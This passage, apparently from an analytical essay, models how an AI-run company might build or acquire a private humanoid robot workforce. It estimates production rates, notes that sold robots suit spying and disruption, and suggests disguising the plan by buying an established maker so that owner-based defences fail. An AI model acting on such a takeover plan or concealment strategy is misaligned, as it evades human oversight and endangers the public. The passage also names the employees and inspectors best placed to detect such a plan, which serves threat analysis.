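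In the earlier estimate, 33,600 of a million robots sold were suitable for the task, and about 260 of those were left after a week of owners switching them off. A factory that made 1,000 robots a week for the company's own use would produce 33,600 in about eight months, and the company could keep them working for as long as it could power and repair them.

Keeping robots is expensive, because the company gives up the money from selling them and has to pay for buildings, electricity and maintenance. It also gathers them in a few places, and the authorities could cut off the power to a warehouse of 10,000 humanoids far more easily than they could visit 10,000 homes. Robots the company keeps are better suited to work, but those it has sold are better suited to spying and disruption because they are already inside houses, hospitals and other companies' factories.

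Humanoids may not be the best choice for that work. RJ Scaringe, the chief executive of Rivian, told CNN that the human body evolved for reasons that have nothing to do with working in a factory. He has a commercial interest, since he also chairs a company that builds factory robots, but Lee also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper for most tasks. An AI-run company that wanted to produce goods might get more from robot arms bolted to the floor. Those arms would also be much less useful for an attack, because they could not leave the building.

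Buying an established maker would make a private workforce of robots easier to explain. A new company that built thousands of humanoids without selling any would attract attention, but an established maker already has the factory, permits and staff, and its plan to use its own robots would look like Hyundai's. Most of the defences in the eight cases would be useless against such a workforce, because they depend on a separate owner who can refuse an update or remove a SIM card. The company's employees, its suppliers and any inspectors with a right to enter the site would be best placed to notice a hostile purpose.
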